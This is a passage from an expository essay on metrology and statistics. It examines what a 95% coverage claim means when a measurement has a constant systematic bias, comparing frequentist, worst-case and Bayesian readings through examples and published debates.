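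The same difficulty arises over time. Willink classifies errors partly by their time-scale. If a laboratory has its weight recertified every two years, β is constant for two years but varies over decades. A 95% claim might be accurate for the laboratory's results over 40 years, with 20 certificates, but not for the results obtained under any one certificate.

Sometimes there is no population to choose. Sinervo's *Definition and Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in High Energy Physics and Astrophysics* (2003) divides systematic uncertainties into three classes. The first consists of uncertainties that another measurement can reduce. For example, the CDF experiment at Fermilab measured how often collisions produce heavy particles called W bosons, and obtained 2.64 nanobarns, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.01 and a systematic uncertainty of 0.18. Part of the systematic uncertainty came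 from the detector's efficiency, which the physicists could estimate from a sample of Z bosons. That sample has random errors, so the ensemble is clearly the set of samples they would get by repeating the collection. Sinervo recommends calling this kind of uncertainty statistical.

The second class comes from assumptions that the experimenters can't fully check. Some of CDF's 38,628 candidate W bosons were really other particles, and the physicists estimated how many by assuming that two properties of these false candidates were unrelated. To see how much the assumption mattered, they changed the cutoff for one of the properties from 0.3 to 0.8. They estimated 1,344 false candidates, with a statistical uncertainty of 82 and a systematic uncertainty of 672. The 82 describes how much the estimate would vary over other samples of collisions, but it's unclear what population the 672 describes,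 because nobody draws cutoffs at random. Changing the cutoff also doesn't necessarily reveal how wrong the assumption is.

The third class of uncertainty comes from the theory used to interpret the data. The Boomerang experiment mapped faint radiation left over from the early universe, and its scientists compared the map with 6.4 million combinations of six cosmological parameters. Sinervo argues that no ensemble of experiments would reproduce the uncertainty about the theory, because all experiments take place in the same universe. He concludes that a purely frequentist approach therefore fails, whereas Bayesians can assign probabilities to the theories.

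The spread of the population may be unclear even when the population itself is clear. Cowan (2021), in *Errors on Errors*, notes that the standard deviation of a systematic error is sometimes well known, for instance from the size of a control sample, and sometimes "at best a guess". A wrong guess changes the average coverage. If a laboratory assumes τ = 1 but the real value is 2, the ±2.77 interval for one reading has 78.5% coverage, and the interval for a very large number of readings has 67%.

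Disagreement between measurements can indicate such mistakes, but it doesn't affect the uncertainty in the usual calculation. In Cowan's example, the least-squares average of 9 ± 1 and 11 ± 1 is 10 ± 0.71, and so is the average of 5 ± 1 and 15 ± 1. *Implementing Errors on Errors* (2025) compares two proposals for treating the quoted uncertainties as uncertain themselves, a Bayesian one by Giulio D'Agostini and a frequentist one by Cowan. Both typically use a gamma distribution, which covers only positive values, for the quoted uncertainty. Treating the uncertainties this way makes intervals more realistic when several measurements disagree. A laboratory with one weight and one certificate has nothing to compare, so it still has to judge how far to trust the certificate.

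### Recognizable subsets

The statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a probability applies to an individual case only if nobody can recognize a subset containing that case in which the proportion is different. If 95% of all intervals contain the true value, but only 90% of those with some visible feature do, then 95% is the wrong figure for an interval with that feature.

For instance, a laboratory might own a perfect reference weight and a poor one with τ = 2, and pick one at random for each job. With σ = 1, an interval of ±3.68 has 95% coverage on average, but almost 100% for jobs with the perfect weight and 90% for jobs with the poor one. Since the laboratory knows which weight it used, it has no reason to quote the average. It can report ±1.96 for the perfect weight and ±4.38 for the poor one, which gives 95% coverage in both groups and shorter intervals on average. This is the purpose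 of Willink's conditional confidence intervals.

Conrad and colleagues note that, for their fixed detector, the ensemble with one efficiency can be seen as the larger ensemble restricted to cases with that efficiency. They show that the two ensembles have different coverage. Statisticians call a quantity ancillary if its distribution carries no information about the unknown being estimated, and many hold that inferences should be conditional on ancillary quantities. Conrad and colleagues leave open whether that principle applies here. Unlike the choice between two weights, the true efficiency is unknown, so a physicist can't tell which restricted ensemble the experiment belongs to.

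The customer of a single laboratory is in the same position. All the customer's certificates come from that laboratory, so the subset is easy to recognize, and its success rate is almost certainly not 95%. But the customer doesn't know whether it is higher or lower. In 1959, Robert Buehler turned Fisher's idea into a betting game in which an opponent who sees the data may bet for or against an interval at the odds implied by its stated confidence. The 95% is open to objection if the opponent has a strategy that wins on average whatever the unknown values are. G. K. Robinson later classified the bets by how reliably they win.

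The customer could bet at odds of 19 to 1 against every ±2.77 interval from the laboratory. If β = 2, the intervals miss 22% of the time, and the customer gains about 3.40 on average for every 1 staked. If β = 0, the customer loses about 0.89. Over the whole population of laboratories, the bets break even on average. So the customer has no strategy that is sure to win, and knowing only the laboratory's name is not enough to refute the 95% figure.

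This defence lasts only until the customer learns something about β. Suppose a national laboratory reweighs ten of the customer's parts very precisely. The average difference estimates β with a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32 units. If that difference is 2, the customer knows that the original laboratory belongs to a subset with a coverage of roughly 78%, and can bet profitably against the 95% claim or simply subtract 2 from that laboratory's results. Average coverage is hardest to apply when the customer has good reason to doubt the 95% but too little information for a better figure, for example after one failed check.

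### Whose success rate?

In the section of his book headed "But what success rate? Whose uncertainty?", Willink treats uncertainty as specific to an observer. The laboratory, its customer and the regulator see different sets of intervals, so they can experience different success rates.

Willink and White give an example where this matters in practice. A manufacturer labels packets of biscuits as 200 g and, to allow for weighing errors, accepts only packets that weigh somewhat more than 200 g on its balance. Suppose the balance has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 g and comes from a population of balances whose biases also have a standard deviation of 0.5 g. The combined standard deviation is 0.71 g, so the manufacturer sets the limit 1.64 × 0.71 = 1.16 g above 200 g. Across all such balances, a packet of exactly 200 g has a 5% chance of acceptance. If this manufacturer's balance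 reads 1 g too high, the chance is 37% for every such packet until someone corrects the balance. A shopper who buys biscuits from many manufacturers gets the 5% rate, but an inspector at this factory finds the 37% rate.

The success rate can also depend on whether people count laboratories or certificates. Willink connects the perception of success rates with the Sleeping Beauty paradox, in which scientists put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget any earlier waking. Tails comes up in half of the experiments but accounts for two thirds of the wakings, and philosophers disagree about which figure she should use as the probability of tails when she wakes. The arithmetic is simpler for laboratories. If 95 of 100 laboratories are nearly always right and 5 are nearly always wrong, 95% of laboratories are reliable.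 But if the 5 unreliable laboratories issue 20% of all certificates, only about 80% of certificates are right.

One response is to judge a procedure by its worst case instead of its average. *An extension to GUM methodology* (2013), which covers measurements of several quantities at once, calls a procedure valid if its success rate is at least 95%. The study simulated 10,000 measurements for each setting of the parameters and focused on the lowest success rate. One method had about 95% success and relatively small regions when the errors were uncorrelated, but its success rate fell well below 95% when they were correlated. An average over many settings could have hidden that failure. If the bias is unbounded, however, the lowest success rate is zero, which is the same difficulty that fixed-bias coverage has.

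Willink responds by matching the uncertainty statement to its purpose. His book deals separately with worst-case errors in product testing, where one fixed error can affect a series of decisions.

A laboratory often doesn't know who will use its result or for what. In that case it can follow Zech's suggestion and state the statistical and systematic errors separately. In the balance example, the certificate would give the random part as 20 µg, the bias part as 80 µg, and the source of the 80 µg. A regulator interested in coverage averaged over many laboratories can add the variances to get ±165 µg. A factory that always uses the same laboratory can look up the strict limit on the weight's error, if there is one, and calculate an interval for the worst case.

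## Coverage as degree of belief about the bias

A customer who receives a certificate usually wants to know how far this result is likely to be from this object's mass, given what anyone knows about the balance and its reference weight. Bayesians answer this question directly. They treat the bias as a single unknown value and use a probability distribution to describe what the laboratory knows about it. A worst-case interval instead relies on an assumed limit on the bias, and average coverage concerns other weights.

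### A coin under a hand

In a 2014 talk at a Consultative Committee for Thermometry (CCT) workshop, a metrologist used a coin to explain probability as degree of belief. Before the toss, most people give heads a probability of 50%. If the speaker tosses the coin, hides it under a hand and asks again, most people still answer 50%, although the coin has landed. A strict frequentist can give a probability only before the toss, because afterwards the coin no longer varies. The 50% given after the toss describes what the audience knows about the coin.

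Like the hidden coin, the bias of the balance already has a fixed value, which it took when somebody certified the reference weight. A frequentist who wants a probability for the bias has to choose a population of weights or certifications to count over. A Bayesian can combine the supplier's record, the weight's age and the laboratory's own experience as evidence about the one weight on the balance. The Bayesian still has to judge how much each piece of evidence counts, but doesn't have to treat one of the populations as the right one.

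*Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability* (D'Agostini, 2000) gives an example in which nearly everyone accepts such a probability. Six boxes look the same and hold five balls each. One box has no white balls, the next has one, and so on up to five. Someone picks a box at random, draws a white ball and puts it back. The probability that the next ball from this box is white is now 73%. If they kept drawing balls and putting them back, the proportion of white balls would settle near 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on the box. The 73% is the right figure for a bet on the next ball, even though it isn't a property of the box.

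After a laboratory has made thousands of weighings, the fixed-bias coverage of its interval is close to either 0% or 100%, but the laboratory can't tell which. If it has to act now, it needs a figure that takes both possibilities into account.

### Why the readings never update the bias

To calculate that figure, the laboratory needs a prior for each unknown. Suppose that it knows nothing about the object's mass beforehand, so it uses a flat prior for θ, which favours no value over any other. For β it uses a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of τ. Suppose also that it knows σ. Bayes' theorem says that the posterior, the belief after seeing the data, is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data. The average ȳ contains everything the readings can tell about θ and β, so

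p(θ, β | ȳ) ∝ exp[−n(ȳ − θ − β)²/(2σ²)] × exp[−β²/(2τ²)]

To find what the laboratory should now believe about β alone, add up this expression over all values of θ. For any given β, the first factor is a bell curve in θ with its centre at ȳ − β. Changing β moves the curve sideways but leaves its area the same, so the sum over θ contributes the same constant for every β. This leaves

p(β | ȳ) ∝ exp[−β²/(2τ²)]

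which is the prior. After 10,000 weighings, the laboratory should believe exactly what it believed about β before the first one.

The belief about θ follows in two steps. If the laboratory knew β, it would subtract it from the average, and its belief about θ would be normal with a mean of ȳ − β and a variance of σ²/n. Since it doesn't know β, it has to average over the prior, which adds a variance of τ². The posterior for θ is therefore normal with

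mean = ȳ and variance = σ²/n + τ²

With σ = 100 µg and τ = 80 µg, the prior for the bias supplies 94% of this variance after 25 weighings and more than 99.9% after 10,000. More data therefore make the answer depend almost completely on the prior, whereas in most Bayesian problems a large amount of data brings people who started with different beliefs into agreement.

The weighings are still useful because they determine the sum θ + β to within σ/√n. If a national laboratory later finds that β is exactly 50 µg, the owner of the balance can subtract 50 µg from the average of the 25 weighings, and the standard deviation for θ drops from 82 µg to 20 µg without any new weighings.

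Carobbi and Pennecchi (2015), in *Bayesian Analysis of Repeated Measurements Affected by a Systematic Error*, derive the result for a laboratory that has to estimate σ from its own readings. They treat the shared error as a correlation between the readings, and they get the same mean and a variance of

((n − 1)/(n − 3)) × s²/n + τ²

where s is the standard deviation of the readings. With five weighings, s = 100 µg and τ = 80 µg, the standard deviation for θ is 102 µg, compared with 92 µg if the laboratory had known that σ was 100 µg. The extra factor approaches 1 as n grows, while τ² never changes.

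Carobbi and Pennecchi apply this to a rule for electrical equipment, under which a manufacturer must be at least 80% sure that at least 80% of its units emit less interference than a limit. The manufacturer tests some units and checks that their average plus k standard deviations is below the limit. If the instrument has no systematic error, k falls from 1.51 for five units to 0.95 for 100 units. If the uncertainty of the systematic error is about three times the standard deviation between units, k falls only from 3.93 to 3.66, so testing 95 more units gains the manufacturer very little.

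The readings can change the belief about β if the laboratory already knows something about the object's mass. Suppose that the manufacturer's figure for the mass has a standard deviation of 60 µg, and that the average of a very large number of weighings is 200 µg above it. The laboratory should divide this difference in proportion to the two variances, attributing 128 µg to the balance's bias and 72 µg to error in the manufacturer's figure, each with a standard deviation of 48 µg. The new information comes from comparing the average with the manufacturer's figure, and further weighings would not reduce the 48 µg.

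### One interval, two claims

The 95% credible interval from this posterior is ȳ ± 1.96√(σ²/n + τ²). The same interval has 95% average coverage over a population of laboratories, but here the 95% is a degree of belief about the true value.

Under the belief reading, the result is fixed and θ is uncertain, so the 80 µg summarizes one laboratory's evidence about one weight. If someone reweighed a thousand weights from the population and found a spread of 160 µg instead of 80 µg, the laboratory should widen its interval, but its earlier 95% might still have been reasonable on the evidence it had. Under the ensemble reading, where θ is fixed and the results vary, the same finding would prove the 95% false.

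If 95% coverage expresses a degree of belief about the bias, two laboratories with different evidence can report different 95% intervals for the same object without either having made a mistake. A laboratory can also reason well from its evidence and still be wrong by 200 µg. This interpretation makes the 95% claim more relevant to the single case, but also harder to refute.

### How metrology came to use degrees of belief

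De Courtenay and Grégis (2017), in *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications*, argue that systematic error drove metrologists towards Bayesian statistics. Frequentist methods dealt well with random errors, but a laboratory often knows only the limits of a constant error, such as a gauge maker's statement that the length of a standard is within ±h of its nominal value. These limits are not a standard deviation, so a frequentist could not combine them with the uncertainty from the readings and had to report two separate figures.

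The GUM avoided this problem by turning the limits on the bias into a standard deviation that describes the experimenter's knowledge. De Courtenay and Grégis describe the justification as technical. Frequencies and degrees of belief obey the same mathematical axioms, so the GUM combined them with the same formula.

Raghu Kacker, a statistician at NIST, objected that this left the meaning of the result unclear. Kacker (2000) points out in *An Interpretation of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* that the GUM discourages the terms "true value" and "error", which suggests a Bayesian reading, but takes its multipliers from Student's distribution, which it justifies by frequentist sampling theory. Kacker and Jones (2003), in *On Use of Bayesian Statistics*, called the GUM inconsistent because it recommends frequentist statistics for the Type A components but interprets the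 combined uncertainty as a Bayesian would. They proposed that laboratories either evaluate Type A components by Bayesian methods too or treat the frequentist figures as approximations to the Bayesian ones.

The Bayesian calculation usually changes the uncertainty only slightly. For n normally distributed readings with no bias and no prior information, the Bayesian standard deviation of the mean is the usual s/√n multiplied by √((n − 1)/(n − 3)). In the GUM's example of 20 temperature readings, this factor raises the uncertainty from 0.33 °C to 0.35 °C. With four readings the factor is 1.73, and with three or fewer the Bayesian standard deviation doesn't exist.

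According to Kacker, Sommer and Siebert (2007), in *Evolution of Modern Approaches to Express Uncertainty in Measurement*, the GUM's limitations led to the draft of its Supplement 1. The JCGM published the supplement in 2008. It recommends a Monte Carlo method, according to Lira and Grientschnig (2010), in *Bayesian assessment of uncertainty in metrology*. The method builds a probability distribution for the measurand from the distributions of everything that affects it. For the balance, a computer would draw a value of θ + β from the distribution that the readings support, draw a bias from the distribution for β, subtract the bias from the first value, and repeat this perhaps a million times. The interval is the middle 95% of the differences. Carobbi and Pennecchi's formula describes the distribution of these differences.

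In this procedure the distributions from the readings and the certificate both describe knowledge, which removes the inconsistency that Kacker and Jones criticized. The procedure did not settle the argument, and Willink and White observe that most metrologists still use the mainly frequentist approach of the GUM.

De Courtenay and Grégis make a more fundamental objection, that metrologists used to judge a result by whether it was close to the true value, but under the Bayesian approach they judge it by whether it rationally expresses what the experimenter knows. They want to keep error and accuracy as central ideas, with the true value as a target towards which a community of laboratories corrects its results. This matters for β because a laboratory that is content to have stated its beliefs well has less reason to borrow a second reference weight, which could expose the bias.

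The CCT speaker was more conciliatory and compared the two kinds of uncertainty to measuring techniques that realize different definitions of a quantity. Each may suit different applications. For frequencies, the speaker gave the example of the trade rule that packets must contain the stated quantity on average, which inspectors enforce by sampling.

### A bound is not a prior

Suppose a laboratory knows only that its bias is between −1 and 1 unit. Philip Stark points out in *Constraints versus Priors* that frequentists can use such a constraint directly, whereas Bayesians must first add a probability distribution over the permitted values. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) likewise remark in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* that a range alone is not enough information for a Bayesian.

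The usual choice for the bias is a uniform distribution, here from −1 to 1. With endless readings, the random error disappears and the laboratory knows θ + β exactly. Its belief about θ is then spread evenly from ȳ − 1 to ȳ + 1, and the central 95% of this range is ȳ ± 0.95. If the bias is 0.98, the average is 0.98 above the true value and the interval misses it by 0.03. The same miss occurs every time the laboratory repeats the experiment, so the interval's fixed-bias coverage is zero. The worst-case interval of ȳ ± 1 always contains the true value and is only about 5% wider.

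The Bayesian can reply that the laboratory gave a bias beyond 0.95 a 5% chance, and this was one of those cases. That is a good reply if the laboratory had a reason for the 5%, but the limits alone gave it none. A manufacturer might make its weights slightly too heavy, grind them down and stop as soon as each one is within tolerance. All of its weights would then satisfy the limits, but most would be close to the upper one. If half of them had errors above 0.95, half of the laboratories that used them would report intervals that always miss the true value.

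The GUM's rougher arithmetic happens to avoid this failure. A uniform distribution from −1 to 1 has a standard deviation of 0.58, and doubling it gives ±1.15, which is wider than the limits. The protection disappears when there are many biases. For ten biases of up to 1 unit each, adding variances gives a margin of 3.6, compared with a worst case of 10. The smaller margin depends on the belief that the biases are independent and will mostly cancel, which cannot be inferred from their individual limits.

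### Whose belief?

Because the readings never correct the prior for β, the interval depends heavily on whose prior is used. Suppose the laboratory's metrologist sets τ at 50 µg, and a customer who has had trouble with the same supplier would set it at 150 µg. After thousands of weighings, the laboratory reports ±98 µg as its 95% interval, while the customer's would be ±294 µg. Under the customer's prior, the laboratory's interval has only a 49% chance of containing the true value.

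D'Agostini defends priors that differ from person to person. He requires the bet that expresses a probability to be reversible, so a metrologist who claims 95% must be as willing to bet against the interval as on it at the corresponding odds. This discourages both boasting and excessive caution. He denies that differing priors make the figure arbitrary, because a responsible metrologist has to use all the available evidence, including the fact that someone else would offer different odds. In the example above, the metrologist should ask the customer about the supplier before settling on 50 µg. This requirement works well when the two can talk, but the reader of a certificate often cannot question the person who wrote it.

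Other Bayesians want rules that lead everyone with the same information to the same prior. One such rule is the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. *Bayesian theory of systematic measurement deviations* (Krystek, 2010) uses it to show that someone who knows only the limits of a quantity should adopt the uniform distribution between them. For a quantity that can't be negative and has a single known estimate x, the rule gives an exponential distribution with standard deviation x.

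The result of such a rule can depend on how the laboratory describes the problem. Suppose a technician measures a rod with a scale that may be slightly tilted, and knows only the largest possible tilt. A tilted scale reads too long by an amount proportional to the square of the angle, so the error is less than a quarter of its maximum whenever the angle is less than half of its maximum. If the technician applies a uniform distribution to the angle, the chance of this is 50%. If the technician applies the uniform distribution to the error itself, the chance is 25%. Both distributions express ignorance within known limits, and the technician cannot determine which is right by taking more readings at the same tilt.

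D'Agostini considers it naive to demand that two people with the same information agree, since no two people ever have the same information. He asks when complete ignorance is supposed to occur, at conception or at birth. But he accepts that a prior with minimal information can be useful in some applications.

Supplement 1 combines both approaches. The CCT speaker found it strange that the supplement lets experts express their knowledge about Type B components but prescribes one rule-based prior for every Type A component. That prior is meant for quantities that could have any value, positive or negative, but the supplement applies it even to a mass, which must be positive, or to an artefact whose value the laboratory already knows to within 20 parts per million. This has little effect for the balance, because 25 weighings largely determine θ + β whatever the prior. The choice of τ does matter,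 and the supplement leaves it to the laboratory's judgement.

### When the prior is wrong

A 95% belief-based interval has an average coverage of 95% if the true values and biases in a long series of measurements follow the prior. Among the measurements that produce a given set of data, the proportion of intervals that contain the true value then equals the posterior probability, which is 95%. Since this holds for every set of data, the average over all of them is also 95%.

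Heinrich and colleagues prove this theorem for their particle-counting problem, but consider it of more academic than practical interest when the prior is flat, because very strong signals that nobody expects then dominate the average. The balance's interval has the same coverage for every θ, so this objection doesn't apply to it, and only the prior for β has to match reality.

Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, studied what happens when the match is imperfect and the data can't reveal it. In one of their examples, a survey estimates how common a condition is among 500 people, some of whom don't respond. Gustafson and Greenland measure the difference between respondents and nonrespondents on the log-odds scale, where 0 means no difference. If half of respondents have the condition, a difference of 2 means that 88% of nonrespondents have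 it, and −2 means that 12% do.

They compared three 95% intervals. One ignores the problem and assumes a difference of 0. Another is a worst-case interval for differences between −2 and 2. The third is a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior from −2 to 2, which the survey data never update. They then simulated 10,000 surveys for each of several ways in which nonrespondents might really differ:

| Real difference | Ignoring nonresponse | Worst-case | Bayesian |
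|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from −2 to 2 | 42% | 99% | 95% |
| Spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread evenly from −1 to 3 | 40% | 95% | 84% |
| Spread evenly from −3 to 3 | 30% | 93% | 80% |
| Always 2 | 9% | 95% | 71% |
| Average width (percentage points) | 11 | 33 | 28 |

When the prior matches the real spread, the Bayesian interval has the correct coverage and is shorter than the worst-case interval. Coverage is too high when the real spread is narrower than the prior, and drops to 80% when the real spread is wider. If the difference is always at the edge of the prior, coverage drops to 71%, and it would be lower still in a larger survey. With unlimited respondents, the Bayesian interval would leave out the outermost 2.5% of the prior at each end, so it would never contain the true value when the difference is 2, just as the balance's interval never does when the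 bias is 0.98.

The interval that ignores nonresponse does worst in every row. In effect, it also has a prior, which puts all the probability on a bias of exactly zero. Gustafson and Greenland make this point about conventional confidence intervals in general, and it is a strong argument that a researcher who declines to state a prior is still making a judgement.

Gustafson and Greenland recommend choosing one broad prior that covers the range of reasonable opinion, then simulating how the coverage changes if reality differs from it. They tried this on a study of 4,626 industrial sand workers exposed to silica dust, 109 of whom died of lung cancer, when 68.1 deaths were expected. Nobody had recorded whether the workers smoked, so smoking might have caused some of the excess deaths, and it was impossible to tell how many from the death count. Gustafson and Greenland took their priors for smoking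 habits from a sample of 199 workers and a national survey, and those for the effects of smoking from another large study. With these priors, the 95% interval for the relative risk from silica was 1.12 to 1.73, compared with 1.31 to 1.91 when they assumed that the workers smoked as much as everyone else.

They then changed the priors in eight ways, for example by assuming that smoking was more harmful or that they knew less about the workers' habits. The average coverage stayed between 92.0% and 95.2% because the researchers had good outside evidence about smoking. Researchers can only test the alternatives they think of, so this check would not reveal a second hazard at the sand plants that none of them had considered.

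## Whether a belief-based interval must also succeed in the long run

A customer may accept that a 95% interval expresses a degree of belief and still expect about 95 of every 100 such intervals to contain the true value. Metrologists disagree about whether the customer is entitled to expect this. Belief-based intervals do have that success rate over cases that follow the prior, but a real customer's cases may not.

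### The exchange in *Metrologia*

The argument began in short papers in *Metrologia*. In 2006, when Supplement 1 to the GUM was still a draft, Willink argued that its 95% intervals should contain the measurand in about 95% of independent measurements over time. Hall took the same view in 2008, the year the supplement came out. Lira responded in *On the long-run success rate of coverage intervals* (2008), where he granted that the expectation seems reasonable and examined it through an example. Possolo, Toman and Estler sided with Willink and Hall in 2009. In *On the meaning of coverage probabilities* (2009), Lira used two more examples to argue the opposite, that a coverage probability can only be the degree of belief that the quoted interval contains the unknown value. Willink published comments on that paper in 2010.

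The practical argument for a success rate is that people use uncertainties to weigh risks against costs. Willink and White point out that their biscuit manufacturer overfills every packet if it overstates the uncertainty of its balance, and risks prosecution if it understates that uncertainty. They therefore want at least 95% of a method's 95% intervals to contain the true value, with the intervals as narrow as this allows. They quote the statistician Stevens, who wrote in 1950 that "it is a statistician's duty to be wrong the stated proportion of times".

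A Bayesian can reply that results the laboratory might have obtained but didn't are irrelevant to what anyone should believe about the customer's object. That is a good reason not to define the 95% as a success rate. But if the laboratory's 95% intervals contained the true value only half the time, the customer would have good reason to stop relying on them, however the 95% was defined.

### Intervals that fail

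Several of the critics' test cases involve squares. Suppose a laboratory wants to know Y = X₁² + X₂² and measures X₁ and X₂ with normal errors that have a known standard deviation of 3. It uses Supplement 1's Monte Carlo method, drawing values of X₁ and X₂ from normal distributions centred on the readings and reporting the middle 95% of the resulting values of Y. Willink and White report that when X₁ and X₂ are both 10, this interval contains the true value of Y, 200, less than 90% of the time.

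They blame the method for spreading its draws around the readings instead of the true values. If x is a reading of a true value X, x² is on average X² + σ², because positive and negative errors cancel in x but not in its square. Here σ² is 9, so each squared reading is 9 too high on average, and drawing values around the reading adds another 9. For two quantities, the centre of the distribution is 36 too high on average, although none of the readings is biased.

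With only two quantities, however, the effect on the success rate is smaller than Willink and White report. The interval extends roughly 170 to either side, and its success rate works out to close to 95%. About 4% of the intervals lie entirely above the true value of 200 and about 1% entirely below it. The errors become serious with more terms. For the sum of the squares of 100 quantities that are all 10, the centre is too high by 1,800 on average, but the interval extends only about 1,250 to either side, so it contains the true value about one time in six. For 200 quantities, it does so about 1% of the time.

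In Hall's example, the supplement's method fails even with two quantities. Engineers who make radio-frequency parts want them to reflect as little of the signal as possible. The reflection has two components, X₁ and X₂, and its magnitude is √(X₁² + X₂²). If both components are close to zero, as they are for a nearly perfect part, the supplement's 95% interval for the magnitude misses the true value every time. This happens because the computer draws only positive values for the magnitude, and the interval leaves out the smallest 2.5% of them. The interval starts at 0.225σ if both readings are exactly zero, and higher for any other readings.

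This failure comes partly from reporting the middle 95%. If the laboratory reported everything from zero up to the 95th percentile, the interval would contain a true magnitude of zero every time. Possolo, Toman and Estler blamed some of the failures on how the supplement models the input quantities or summarizes the computer's draws, not on the Monte Carlo method.

Giaquinto and Fabbiano (2016), in *Examples of S1 coverage intervals*, tested the supplement on three sources of incomplete knowledge: dice tosses, additive noise and the rounding of readings. For each source they constructed one example in which the 95% interval had a long-run success rate of 95% and another in which the rate was near zero. They conclude that a Bayesian has to be particularly careful when calculating the distribution of one quantity from the distributions of others. A distribution that works well for X₁ can work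 badly for a function of X₁ and many other quantities.

Intervals can also succeed too often because they are too wide. This happens when a result depends on many quantities with few readings of each, because Supplement 1 enlarges the uncertainty of each average. For six readings of a voltage, it multiplies the uncertainty by 1.29. If the laboratory records the current and the phase at the same time, Supplement 2, which covers measurements of several quantities together, raises the factor to 2.24, although the voltage readings are the same. Willink and White object that merely measuring the current has changed the uncertainty of the voltage.

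### Holding the reading fixed instead of the true value

All these success rates come from repeated measurements of the same true value. In *Interval estimations in metrology* (2014), Giovanni Mana and Carlo Palmisano argued that this is the wrong test for a Bayesian interval. They studied 68% intervals for a quantity θ that must be positive, such as a mass, measured with an unbiased instrument whose readings have a known standard deviation u.

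The conventional interval is the reading plus or minus u. In a simulation that fixes θ and draws a new reading each time, this interval contains θ 68% of the time, whatever θ is. But if θ must be positive, some of the intervals are absurd. A reading of −1.5u, for example, gives an interval from −2.5u to −0.5u, which contains no positive values. Discarding such intervals and measuring again does not help, because the success rate then exceeds 68% by an amount that depends on the unknown θ. For a θ close to zero, the rate becomes 81%.

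The Bayesian interval uses a uniform prior over positive values, so it never includes impossible ones. For a reading of 0.5u, it runs from 0.30u to 1.72u. Willink simulated such intervals with θ fixed and found that their success rate was wrong when θ was small. The rate works out at 79% if θ = u, 73% if θ = 0.5u and only 9% if θ = 0.1u, because most intervals then start above θ.

Mana and Palmisano call this result Willink's paradox and explain it by what each probability is conditional on. The conventional 68% is the probability that the interval will contain θ, given θ, so it is calculated over many readings of one true value. The Bayesian 68% is the probability that θ lies in the interval, given the reading, so it is calculated over many possible true values for one reading, and therefore for a single interval.

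They tested this in a second simulation with a fixed reading x₀. The computer starts with any true value, draws a reading, and shifts the true value by the difference between x₀ and that reading, so that the reading becomes x₀. If the shifted true value is negative, the computer discards it. Otherwise it checks whether the value lies in the interval for x₀. The Bayesian interval now succeeds 68% of the time for every x₀. The conventional interval's success rate varies with x₀, from 77% for a reading of 0.5u to zero for readings below −u.

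Mana and Palmisano conclude that both methods are correct but solve different problems. A statistician who sells intervals to many customers needs the conventional ones, because they ensure that the stated fraction of customers get an interval containing the true value. Someone who must act on one result, for example by choosing a value of the Planck constant to redefine the kilogram, needs the Bayesian ones.

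The answer is sound as far as it goes, but the second simulation depends on the prior more than it seems to. Mana and Palmisano say that the uniform prior "emerges naturally" from their procedure. It does so because shifting the true value gives all positive values equal weight, as a uniform prior does. In a workshop that makes components with reflections close to zero, the true values behind a given reading would not be spread evenly, and the Bayesian interval could then fail even on cases with the same reading.

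### The cases one laboratory can collect

Mana and Palmisano's instrument has no bias. A constant bias adds another unknown, which can stay fixed or vary across the cases counted, and fixing the reading does not determine which. With σ = 1 and τ = 1, the balance's interval for a single reading is ±2.77. In this example, the laboratory's bias is β = 2. The table gives the interval's success rate for four sets of cases, assuming that any varying masses are spread evenly and any varying biases follow the prior.

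| Fixed | Varies | Success rate | Who could collect the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and reference weight | Reading | 78% | This laboratory |
| Reading and reference weight | Object | 78% | This laboratory, with many objects |
| Object | Reading and reference weight | 95% | Many laboratories |
| Reading | Object and reference weight | 95% | Many laboratories with many objects |

If the laboratory weighs thousands of objects and keeps only those that gave a reading of, say, 1,000 units, their true masses centre on 998, because the same reference weight added 2 to every reading. The interval from 997.23 to 1,002.77 contains 78% of them. Calculating the success rate over objects with the same reading, instead of over repeated measurements of the same object, corrects it for Mana and Palmisano's positive quantity. For the balance, the success rate stays the same unless the reference weight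 changes.

A laboratory that wants to check its 95% belief can generate the cases in the first two rows, but it needs the true masses to count the successes. If a better laboratory supplies them, the result shows whether β is large. It does not show that the 95% was unreasonable before anyone knew β, just as finding tails under the hand does not show that 50% was the wrong probability for heads.

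Learning β gives the laboratory one test of its prior. If τ is 80 µg and β turns out to be 200 µg, the bias is 2.5 standard deviations from zero. Under the prior, a bias at least that far from zero should occur in about one case in 80. That would be a reason to doubt the prior, but one such result can't refute it.

Testing the intervals repeatedly requires more than one bias. Suppose the laboratory replaces its weight every two years, makes so many weighings that random error is negligible, and eventually learns the bias of each old weight. If its τ is correct, its 95% intervals should miss the true value in about 1 of 20 periods. If τ is half as large as it should be, they should miss in 6 or 7. Twenty periods would usually be enough to tell the difference, but they take 40 years. It would be quicker to pool one metrologist's judgements about many unrelated biases, such as those of weights,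 thermometers and voltage standards, and count how often the 95% intervals contained the true value.

A laboratory can therefore check its belief about a constant bias in the long run, but not by repeating the measurement. Lira is right that 78% success with one weight does not contradict the laboratory's degree of belief, but the laboratory should worry, as Willink and Hall say, if its beliefs about many different biases are regularly too confident.

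### Predicting the next draw

In *Coverage Intervals*, Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021) give the supplement's intervals a different meaning. They begin with an iron ore powder that NIST sells in 100 g bottles as a reference material. Sixteen determinations of its iron content, two from each of eight bottles, averaged 67.10%, with a standard deviation of 0.47 percentage points. Two 95% intervals are correct here, for different targets. The interval for the average content of all the bottles is 66.85% to 67.35%. A customer cares about one bottle, and the interval for a single new determination is much wider, from 66.07% to 68.14%.

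Stoudt and colleagues then ask what the supplement's Monte Carlo interval is meant to contain. If a computer draws seven values of a quantity, they divide the number line into eight slots: one below the smallest value, six between neighbouring values and one above the largest. Over many repetitions of the procedure, an eighth draw is equally likely to land in each slot, whatever the distribution. An interval made of seven slots therefore contains the next draw 7/8, or 87.5%, of the time. In practice, the computer draws about a million values and the interval covers 95% of the slots. Stoudt and colleagues conclude that such an interval predicts the next draw from the distribution but is not guaranteed to capture its mean or median. They attribute much of the criticism from Hall, Willink and others to not recognizing this.

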